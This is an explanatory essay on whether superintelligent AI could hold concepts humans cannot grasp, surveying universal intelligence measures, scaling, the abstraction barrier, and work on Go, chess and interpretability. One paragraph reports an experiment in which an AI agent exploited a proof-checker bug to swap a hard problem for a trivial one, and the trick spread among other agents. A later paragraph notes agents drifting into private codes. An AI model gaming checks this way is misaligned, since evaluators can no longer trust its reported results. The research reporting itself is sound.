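The hardware claim implies that people could, in principle, eventually find any answer that a machine could, as long as they can recognise a correct answer when they see it, as with a proof or a jigsaw puzzle. They could list all possible programs, run each one by hand for longer and longer, and check the results. This would take an absurd amount of time, but no insight or help from the machine. The method fails when people cannot recognise the right answer. They could still carry out the machine's own program by hand, but then the machine's designers or the machine itself would have done the thinking.

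The argument from universality doesn't rule out gaps in understanding between people and a superintelligence. Ruling them out requires the conjecture that people can understand anything that has an explanation. Humanity's record in science is some evidence for this conjecture, since people have come to understand many things that evolution didn't prepare them for. But the record would be the same if people could understand only some of what is true, because they can't list the ideas they have missed.

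Universality also does not rule out gaps in practice, and Deutsch's hope of closing them depends on timing. Harris asked him to imagine machines that think a million times faster than people, so that a week for us is about 20,000 years for them. Deutsch replied that the machines would have done one year of thinking before they had done 20,000, and that people could use the same technology to speed up their own brains. Harris asked what would happen if such machines were easier to build than to link to a brain. Deutsch found this implausible but did not claim that the theory of computation ruled it out. If it happened, people might be able in principle to understand every idea the machines had, but still fall further behind each week than they could catch up in a lifetime.

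## Can more computing power or more copies produce a difference in kind?

AI has advanced largely because companies trained bigger models with more computing power. If they continue, they might produce a mind that differs from ours in kind, or only one that is faster and knows more. A mathematical theory of intelligence describes what would happen if computing power were unlimited.

### A score for every possible agent

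The Legg-Hutter score rates people, animals and machines on the same scale. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set it out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses each action on the basis of everything observed so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, meaning a task together with the world in which it takes place. It answers each action with an observation and a reward. The agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in.
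- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total is always between 0 and 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple tasks count for most. Suppose there were only three tasks, with complexities of one, two and three bits:

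| Task | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Harder | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hardest | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total score | | 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.6 | 0.35 + 0.175 + 0.075 = 0.6 |

The agents have the same score, but A can't do the hardest task at all. Genewein and colleagues also point out that agents with similar scores may have very different abilities, unless the scores are the highest possible. So the fact that the score is a continuum doesn't rule out a difference in kind. A single task with a complexity of 100 bits has a weight of less than one in a million trillion trillion, so a machine that learned to do it perfectly would hardly raise its score, even if no human could ever do it.

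The weights also depend on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure complexity. In a language with a built-in command for the hardest task, that task might have the shortest program. If the weights of the simple and hardest tasks changed places, A would score 0.3 and B about 0.56. The choice of language can change any complexity by only a limited number of bits, because a program of fixed length can translate one language into another. Theorists often ignore the choice for this reason, but even ten bits change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

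Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to rate decision-making across many environments but rejects this justification, arguing that the tasks people care about most may not be simple.

### The agent with the highest score

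Hutter had earlier described AIXI, a hypothetical agent that gets the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation, it updates these probabilities and chooses the action with the highest long-run reward, averaged over all the hypotheses. It explores only as long as what it learns is likely to increase its later reward.

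No other agent can do better than AIXI on the weighted average, though a specialist may beat it at any particular task. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to consider every possible program, including programs that run for ever, and no general method can identify all of those. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) explains that the score itself is only "asymptotically computable". More computing power could bring an estimate closer to the true value but never make it exact, so the measure is hard to turn into a practical test.

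Computable approximations of AIXI exist, and they improve with more computing power, so in theory a machine could become superintelligent without any new method. More computing power is a purely quantitative change, but it can also extend the range of ideas a mind can reach. A search that only has time to try programs of up to 20 bits can't find a law of nature that takes 100 bits to write down, but the same search with enough time would find it.

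The work of a brute-force search grows exponentially with the length of the programs it tries, as in Aaronson's example of searching for proofs. Going from 20 bits to 100 means trying about a trillion trillion times as many programs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows roughly tenfold every year. Each year, hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, investment grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms do the same work with a third of the computing. If this lasted ten years, effective computing power would be ten billion times what it is now, but a brute-force search could handle programs only about 33 bits longer, which is the length of four letters of ordinary text.

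### Better assumptions

Practical AI systems avoid most of this search by making assumptions about what the answer will look like. Strong chess programs examine far fewer positions than an exhaustive search would, because they have learned which moves are worth considering. Language models learn similar assumptions from huge amounts of text.

Assumptions can also rule out the right answer. A program that considers only circular orbits will quickly find the circle that best fits a planet's movements, but no amount of computing power will let it find an ellipse. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that more computing power is enough to reach ASI in theory, but that in practice systems with strong built-in assumptions eventually stop improving and somebody has to find a better method. They say this also applies to letting today's models think for longer before they answer, which helps at first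 but soon levels off.

Larger models have so far improved fairly predictably. Their error often follows an approximate power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power cuts it by the same proportion. If that proportion were 10%, ten billion times the power would reduce the error to about 35% of its original level. This would be useful, but nothing in such a curve indicates a new kind of thinking. Developers may also run short of good text to train on, perhaps before the end of this decade, though AI-generated data and practice in simulated environments may make up for it.

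Some theoretical arguments suggest that present methods could produce much more capable AI. A model that learned to predict every kind of data as well as possible would come close to the part of AIXI that forms hypotheses, and engineers could then add planning. Genewein and colleagues call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

If a large model can do something that smaller ones can't do at all, a difference in size may have produced a difference in kind. In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported many "emergent abilities" of this sort. On some tasks, such as arithmetic, small models did little better than guessing, while models above a certain size did much better.

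Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump often came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and gets no credit unless every digit is right. If its chances of getting each digit right are independent, a steady improvement in single digits looks like this:

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
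| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The ability would seem to appear suddenly to someone who looked only at complete answers, even though giving credit for each correct digit would show it growing gradually.

The dispute is unresolved. Genewein and colleagues cite the earlier papers and 2025 work by Berti and colleagues, but conclude only that at least some of the jumps may be artefacts of measurement. One open problem they list is how to design tests that can distinguish real leaps in reasoning from jumps created by the scoring.

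Neither outcome would settle whether a superintelligence would differ from us in kind. Arithmetic was a new ability for language models, but people could already do it, so even a sudden jump need not take a model beyond human thought. And as the comparison with extinct human relatives showed, gradual improvements can add up to something an earlier mind could never do. The marking also matters in practice, because a bridge design that is 90% right may be useless. A smooth improvement in a model's skill can therefore make a sudden difference to what people can use it for.

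### Many copies of a human-level mind

More computing power can also run more copies of the same system. Genewein and colleagues think that even if individual AI systems never got far beyond human level, millions or billions of them, each running much faster than a person, would very probably amount to ASI. They cite an estimate by MacAskill and Moorhouse that the number of AI systems that can run at once may grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, 1,000 human-level systems would become more than 15 million in three years.

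Human organisations can't grow as quickly as a group of AI copies could. According to figures from the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, cited by Genewein and colleagues, keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training a researcher takes years, but a company that already had an artificial one could start 18 copies within hours if it had enough spare computers.

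The copies would also have some advantages over new employees. Copying an AI system copies its memories as well as its program, so a company could train one specialist and then run thousands of copies. Copies of an AI chief executive could talk to every employee individually, which might make several layers of management unnecessary. Copies could pool what they learn, though watching what another copy did may not reveal why it worked.

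Genewein and colleagues say that human groups outperform individuals mainly because groups can do many things at once and their members specialise. They note that Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. AI copies can clearly do many things at once too, but the time this saves depends on the task. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that must be done in sequence, even an unlimited number of workers can finish it at most ten times faster than one.

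It is less clear whether copies can benefit from diversity. If 101 advisers each have a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If all 101 make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Different instructions can make copies of one model behave somewhat differently, but nobody knows how far this can replace the variety in a human team. Genewein and colleagues say that AI teams today gain mostly from working in parallel, and that their specialisation is often superficial.

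Research on AI teams is still at an early stage. The studies that Genewein and colleagues cite look at how teams save time by using more computing in total, and how this depends on whether the task can be divided and how the team is organised. Researchers don't yet know which kinds of problems a team can solve that none of its members could, or whether a given amount of computing power is better used to run many copies or one larger model.

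In one recent experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the problems became difficult, one agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Without being told to, some agents warned the others and the organisers about the cheating and eventually staged a boycott. Sharing discoveries quickly helps a team of agents only if the discoveries are correct.

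If a huge team of human-level AI systems outperformed every human organisation, it would be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. No person could follow all of its work, just as no person can follow everything that happens in a large company or a financial market, but a person could understand each member's contribution. Copies alone would therefore create a very large gap in practice, but they would create a gap in principle only if the team came up with ideas that people couldn't learn.

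### The abstraction barrier

Some researchers suspect that current AI, which is trained on human writing, can recombine human concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones. This hypothesis is called the abstraction barrier. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes abstraction as turning a recurring pattern into a reusable building block, which can make new thoughts possible. Newton's concept of force, for instance, let physicists treat a falling apple and the moon's orbit as the same kind of event.

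The hypothesis comes from Alexander Lerchner, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of Genewein's co-authors. He bases it on an argument about consciousness from his paper *The Abstraction Fallacy*, published in March 2026, which roughly goes like this:

1. Nature contains continuous physical processes and no symbols. In a computer chip, for example, there are only voltages.
2. A voltage counts as a 1 or a 0 only because someone has decided to treat it that way. Lerchner calls this someone the mapmaker.
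3. The mapmaker has to be a being with experiences, who can connect symbols with the world.
4. So a computer only manipulates symbols that such a being has already defined. It can't be conscious just by computing, and it can't discover basic new concepts by itself.

Lerchner says these views are not his employer's, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).

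Many philosophers would reject step 2 because they think a mechanism computes because of how its parts are organised, whether or not anyone interprets it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Lerchner against this view. It argues that very different mechanisms, such as brains and chips, can count as doing the same computation only if someone groups them together, so this view needs a mapmaker too. It also stresses that Lerchner's main target is the claim that AI could be conscious.

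The step from consciousness to new concepts is weaker. Engineers decide how a camera turns light into numbers, but a program can then sort the images by a property that no engineer thought of. If using this property helps the machine predict diseases or design engines, the machine has passed the limit that matters for superintelligence, whether or not it has experiences. This holds even if, as Lerchner could say, the property becomes a concept only when a conscious being interprets it. AIXI is a theoretical example, since its hypotheses are all possible programs, most of which correspond to no human concept.

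Genewein and colleagues give a more practical reason to take the barrier seriously. They imagine an AI model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton in that text. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Today's models got such concepts from people, who developed them over centuries by observing the world and testing their ideas. On this view, AI has improved so fast on tests because it was catching up with what people already knew, and it may slow down once it has caught up.

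The comparison is somewhat unfair, because no person living in 1600 could have reasoned their way to general relativity either. The theory took many generations of scientists, who could build telescopes and run experiments, and the model in the example can do neither. A fairer comparison would let many models run experiments and pass on their results for a long time. The example does show that even a great deal of text can't replace observations that nobody has made yet.

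Machines may also form fewer abstractions than people do. Genewein and colleagues report Neil Lawrence's argument that people think in abstractions because they communicate so slowly. Our brains process far more than we can say, so we have to summarise. Computers can exchange huge amounts of raw data, so they may need simple concepts less, or they may develop quite different ones. If Lawrence is right, the bandwidth that helps copies work together could make each copy worse at the simplification that science depends on.

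### Einstein's jump

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a test of whether AI can form new concepts. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis says a system that passed would be an AGI. That bar is far above the ability of a typical person, since almost nobody could have done what Einstein did. In 2025, discussing an earlier version of the test, Hassabis said of AI that "clearly today, the answer is no".

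Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a procedure in *The Einstein Test*. Developers would first hand over their system's design and training method. A committee of experts would then choose a historical breakthrough, keeping it secret so that the developers couldn't prepare the system for it. The committee would give the system all the knowledge available before the breakthrough.

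General relativity is a good choice because there was so little data to learn from. Zahavy explains in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that Newton's theory of gravity had one known failure, a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. Physicists also knew that all objects fall at the same rate. In Newton's theory, this is because an object's resistance to being moved exactly matches the pull of gravity on it. Newton had confirmed the match to one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later confirmed it to one part in a billion. Einstein made this familiar fact central to general relativity.

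Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a rule from many examples, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction invents an explanation for a surprising fact. He thinks language models are good at induction and rapidly getting better at deduction, so a modern model could plausibly derive the results of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. But he calls such models "structurally incapable" of abduction, the "jump" that led Einstein to those assumptions. Einstein made this jump by imagining physical situations, so Zahavy proposes giving AI a realistic internal model of the physical world.

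Zahavy's example shows that general relativity didn't come from finding patterns in lots of data, but not that abduction is a separate mechanism that language models can't have. AIXI has no special mechanism for jumps. It would have the equations of general relativity among its hypotheses from the start, and would come to favour them if they explained the observations better than simpler rivals. Real systems can't list all hypotheses, so they need some way to come up with promising ones, and nobody has shown that a language model can't learn to do that. Even if Zahavy is right about language models, his remedy is another kind of machine, so his argument doesn't set a limit for AI in general.

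Genewein and colleagues connect the test with three levels of creativity described by Margaret Boden, who studied creativity in people and computers. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing set of rules or a style. Their example is AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert commentators and was very effective. Transformative creativity produces a new way of thinking, such as quantum theory or Cubism. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI's achievements so far belong mostly to the first two levels, and that ASI may require the third.

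But people have reached the third level too. A machine that rediscovered general relativity would have got past the abstraction barrier, but thousands of physics students learn that theory every year. The test can therefore show whether a machine is as creative as the greatest scientists, but not whether it could have ideas that people can't understand.

### Models from the past

In 2026 several groups built language models from old texts, which makes a rough version of the test possible. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on an article in *Nature*, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on texts from before 1900. Hla described to the model some experiments that physicists of the time couldn't explain, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. When asked about the photoelectric effect, in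 which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it didn't develop the idea, and most of its answers only imitated the style of old physics texts.

The largest model of this kind in April 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on English texts from before 1931 and tested whether such models could learn from a few examples to write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. The models solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, a model saw a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forwards, and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. The models' results improved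 slowly but steadily with size.

*Nature*'s article and Zhang's report present such results as a sign that AI is still a long way from breakthroughs like Einstein's. The results are weak evidence for a permanent barrier, because the models are small and much less capable than today's best models. A model that can barely write one line of Python would be unlikely to discover general relativity even if no barrier existed. Training a much better model on historical text alone will also be hard. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of such text, which should be enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Nobody yet knows what a model as strong as today's best would do with only the knowledge of 1911.

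Later knowledge can also leak in and make a model look more original than it is. Talkie had learned that Franklin D. Roosevelt became president in 1933, and Zhang reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Dates in archives may be wrong, and modern software for reading scanned pages can insert modern facts. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to pretend that it is living in 1911 doesn't reliably remove what it has learned about later events. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead presents known discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms of the field. This makes it harder for a model to recite an answer, though it may still recognise the puzzle.

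*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well models predict text from before and after the end of their training data. Talkie, a model from the past, needs 41% more bits to encode the later text than the earlier text, and a version of Llama 3.1, a modern model whose data ends in 2023, needs 42% more. By this measure, the models from the past get worse at predicting later text by about as much as a modern one does, but predicting later text is much easier than coming up with the ideas that later people had.

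In another experiment, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues trained an AI model on data from many simulated planetary systems instead of human texts. All the systems obeyed Newton's laws. According to Zhang, the model learned something about the orbits but did not find the law of gravity. It produced a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong. The abstraction barrier is supposed to come from training on human concepts, but this model was trained on hardly any and still failed to find a simple general law. So the way a model learns may matter as much as what it learns from, and switching from books to raw data may not overcome the barrier.

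### New concepts from old ones

The barrier depends on a sharp distinction between recombining concepts and forming new ones, but new concepts are often combinations of old ones. For example, mathematicians can build fractions from pairs of whole numbers. If AI can combine human concepts freely and keep the useful combinations, it may get far beyond the concepts it started with.

There are signs that AI has begun to make conceptual advances. In May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions and didn't just search by brute force. He notes that it still built on ideas from the mathematical literature, and he doesn't compare it to Einstein's breakthrough. But most human mathematicians also build on the literature and introduce small abstractions, so if the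 only barrier is equalling Einstein, nearly all scientists have failed to cross it too.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI could get past the barrier by forming concepts from sensor data and testing them in the physical world, as scientists do. The testing would slow it down, because faster thinking doesn't speed up experiments. Mathematics doesn't require experiments, so AI could form and test new concepts there much faster.

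If the barrier holds, it counts against a difference in kind. An AI that could only recombine human concepts might still be much faster than people and have a far better memory, and a large enough collective of such systems might meet DeepMind's definition of ASI. People could never keep up with it, but because it would be using human concepts, they should be able to follow any single step of its reasoning given enough time.

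## Do AI systems already use concepts that people lack?

Any abstraction barrier would come from training on human writing, and some game-playing programs have had no such training. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, began with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself, so it didn't copy its concepts from people. Because games are easy to score, results can also show whether an unfamiliar way of playing works.

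### Move 37

In March 2016, in the second game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a 37th move that seemed to violate long-standing Go traditions. AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000 (Brinkmann et al., 2022, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*). AlphaGo won the match, and Move 37 became the standard example of a machine finding an idea that people had missed.

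AlphaGo's estimate measured how likely people were to play the move, not whether they could understand it. Lee said that AlphaGo's play made him wonder whether the moves he had known were right, and that he needed to study Go more.

The programs are much stronger than people. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, a 2025 study of Go openings, puts the rating of AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, at 5,185 and reports that no human has passed 3,900. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 1,285 points lower would win about one game in 1,600. Gobet and Sala (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, quote Ke Jie, who said after losing to AlphaGo that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". But a program could in theory be that strong just by calculating further ahead, so researchers have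 to look inside it to find out whether it uses concepts that people lack.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Many of the concepts researchers found inside AlphaZero were ones people already use. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) could predict the values of many human chess concepts from the program's internal activity, although the program had never seen a human game. A machine that learns to play chess well evidently develops many of the same ideas as people.

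Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people had not arrived at. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it by a list of weights, *v*, on the numbers that make up AlphaZero's internal activity. One layer of the program has 16,384 such numbers. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play it preferred with lines it rated lower, and searched for weights, most of them zero, that satisfied this condition at each step:

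v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is the internal activity along the better line and z⁻ the activity along the worse one. Each product is a weighted sum of that activity, so *v* picks out something more strongly present in the plan AlphaZero chose. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. To find ideas the program had learned late in its training, they used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed.

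This produced many candidates, including known ideas and ones that applied to only one position. To select useful concepts, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

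They then tested the remaining concepts for novelty by trying to rebuild each one from patterns of activity in AlphaZero's own games, and again from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently rebuilt it better, which removed 27.1% of those concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both stages.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

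| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since four people is a very small sample. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions. The players may have improved only because they learned to look for unusual moves, though grandmasters already do that routinely.

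One puzzle illustrates these ideas. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, provoking Black to advance a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection of Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen later for a bishop and a knight. By the usual count, White gave up nine points of material for six, and gained only a long-term advantage.

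Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero places less importance on material than humans do and switches more quickly from one side of the board to the other. These are differences of emphasis, which people can correct once they notice them.

The study discarded every concept that the weaker version of AlphaZero failed to learn, so it could not have found a concept that no one can learn. It also does not show that any of the discarded concepts were impossible to learn.

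Parts of some chess programs may be less like human thought. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but with only 50 to 65% in its deeper layers, whose representations the paper calls "alien". The deeper layers might contain concepts people lack, or they might combine familiar information into a choice of move in a form that the test could not read.

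### How human Go changed

Go players have had years to learn from superhuman programs, so their games provide a much larger test. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, estimated how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning. If the best move would have given a 55% chance and the player's move gave 52%, the move scored 97 out of 100.

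The quality of Go play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, moves that departed from every recorded game were on average about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.1 points, because new moves had improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6.

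The players must have learned something general about which moves are good, rather than simply memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested for memorisation in several ways. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence never seen before. Players' replies also improved when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's recommendations and a memorised sequence would not have helped.

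The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the improvement, but *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, cites a natural experiment in Go that supports that explanation. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

Brinkmann and colleagues cite research on matches from the past 300 years, in which human players' moves matched those of an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero increasingly often over time, and much more often after 2017. People were therefore able to find or learn at least part of what the programs discovered. The best programs are still far stronger than people in ordinary play, and nobody knows how much of the remaining gap comes from concepts and how much from calculation.

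### Unlikely ideas and impossible ones

Language models learn from human writing, so one would expect them to share most human concepts. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether the models might also have concepts that people lack. They distinguish ideas that people were unlikely to have from concepts that people cannot have. The research directions that Artiles and colleagues describe are of the first kind, because they make scientific sense but existing research communities would be unlikely to propose them. Scientists can understand and test such an idea once someone writes it down. Similarly, Go players were unlikely to think of AlphaGo's Move 37 but could understand it once they saw it.

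Pierucci and colleagues are interested in something stronger, which they call a xeno-representation. A model has one when it internally represents and uses a distinction for which no adequate human concept exists. A new combination of familiar things doesn't qualify. For example, anyone who knows about people and fish can understand what a mermaid would be, even though mermaids don't exist.

One possible concept that people lack is whatever lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof. People can't say what that would be, but a model may represent both as points in the same space, and any two points have a midpoint. The midpoint would count as a concept only if the model used it, for instance if changing the activity there had consistent effects on its output.

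They argue that such distinctions are possible because, if a model had infinitely many possible internal states, there would be more properties of those states than finite descriptions. Each property divides the states into those that have it and those that don't. All finite descriptions, whether in words, formulas or computer code, would fit on one endless numbered list, but the mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include every way of dividing up an infinite set.

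Real models store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states. Every property of those states therefore has a finite description, even if it is only a list of the states that have the property, but the description may be too long to write out. For example, a hundred units that can each be on or off have about 10³⁰ possible states, and most properties of those states would each take about 10³⁰ yes-or-no entries to specify.

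The same arithmetic applies to a hundred light switches, which have no concepts. Nearly all the properties counted are arbitrary collections of states with nothing in common, and there is no reason for a model to use them. A real model also computes every distinction it makes with a program and a finite set of stored numbers, which together provide a finite description of that distinction. The model therefore can't use any property that is too complicated for anyone to write down.

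A trillion stored numbers may be a description no one could understand, but we can't learn anything about understanding by counting descriptions. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models contain xeno-representations, and all their examples are hypothetical.

### Finding a representation before naming it

Their practical proposal is more useful. Researchers would look for patterns of internal activity that recur in many contexts, then strengthen or remove a pattern and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size. They would repeat the test on new data, because anyone who examines enough patterns will find some that seem important by chance. They would try to interpret the pattern only after these tests.

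Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the internal activity of language models that is associated with refusing requests. Removing it made the models refuse much less often, and adding it made them refuse more. But the researchers started with a human category, refusal, and looked for a pattern to match it. Pierucci and colleagues point out that most methods start from human concepts in this way, so they would mainly find human concepts even if models had many others. Researchers have mostly found familiar concepts, but this is therefore only weak evidence that models have no unfamiliar ones.

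Training AI systems to work together might make unfamiliar concepts more likely. Kottur and colleagues found that such systems can do a task almost perfectly using codes they invent, which people find hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues trained systems that could already communicate in human language, and found that their messages drifted away from it when training rewarded only success at the task. But a code can be hard to read and still have an ordinary meaning, as a military cipher does. These experiments therefore show that training can push systems towards private languages, but not that it pushes them towards concepts people can't have.

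### Do different models organise the world alike?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as AI models become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even when one model learned from pictures and another from text. Huh and colleagues suggest this happens because the representations are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. If that were true, capable models might also come to resemble human minds, since people deal with the same reality.

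Researchers can compare two models by giving them matching items, such as photographs and their captions, and checking which items each model places close together. Suppose we take the ten photographs that a vision model places closest to a photograph of a spaniel, and the ten captions that a language model places closest to the spaniel's caption. If six of the photographs belong to captions in the second group, the overlap for that item is 60%. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items, including how far dogs are from bridges.

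In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected such measures for model size. The evidence that models converge on the same overall arrangement became much weaker, but the models still agreed about near neighbours, meaning which items are most alike. They call this more modest claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two hypotheses rest on different standards of agreement. The Platonic hypothesis claims convergence by the most demanding standard, but its evidence comes from the overlap of neighbours, one of the least demanding. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, adds that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious, because the number of possible chance correlations also grows.

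Agreement between models about neighbours gives some reason to expect that they will share many everyday categories with people. Pierucci and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that features shared by independently trained networks are especially likely to match activity in human brains. But two models could also converge on a distinction that no human makes. Disagreement between models doesn't show that one of them has an alien concept, since they could arrange the same familiar concepts differently.

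### Putting internal activity into words

A more direct approach is to translate a model's internal activity into language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model at Anthropic to do this. The first turns a snapshot of the original model's activity into a few paragraphs of text. The second tries to reconstruct the snapshot from that text alone. Training rewards the first copy for text that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

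Always guessing the average activity scores 0 on their scale, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, up from 0.3 to 0.4 when they had only learned to summarise the text the model was reading. So a description a few paragraphs long can preserve much of the information in the snapshot.

People can also learn things from the descriptions about the model's behaviour that its output doesn't reveal. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", the word "rabbit" appeared in the description before the model had begun the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the second copy to convert the edit into a change in the model's activity. About half the time, the new line then ended with a word that fitted the edit, most often "mouse" or "house".

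In another case, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. That led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The model's strange behaviour came from a concept that anyone can understand.

A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the model's thinking consists of human concepts. The descriptions sometimes include false details, such as the name of a king whom the text never mentioned. The reconstruction score also doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so some of the information might lie in choices of wording that mean nothing to a human reader. People might still be able to understand the missing fifth or more, just as they understand faces even though a paragraph about a face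 leaves out most of what a photograph would show.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described the Jacobian lens, a method that identifies patterns of internal activity that make particular words more likely to appear later in a model's output. The lens can therefore reveal concepts that the model is in a position to mention, even if it never does. The team calls the set of these patterns J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares J-space with the small part of human brain activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning.

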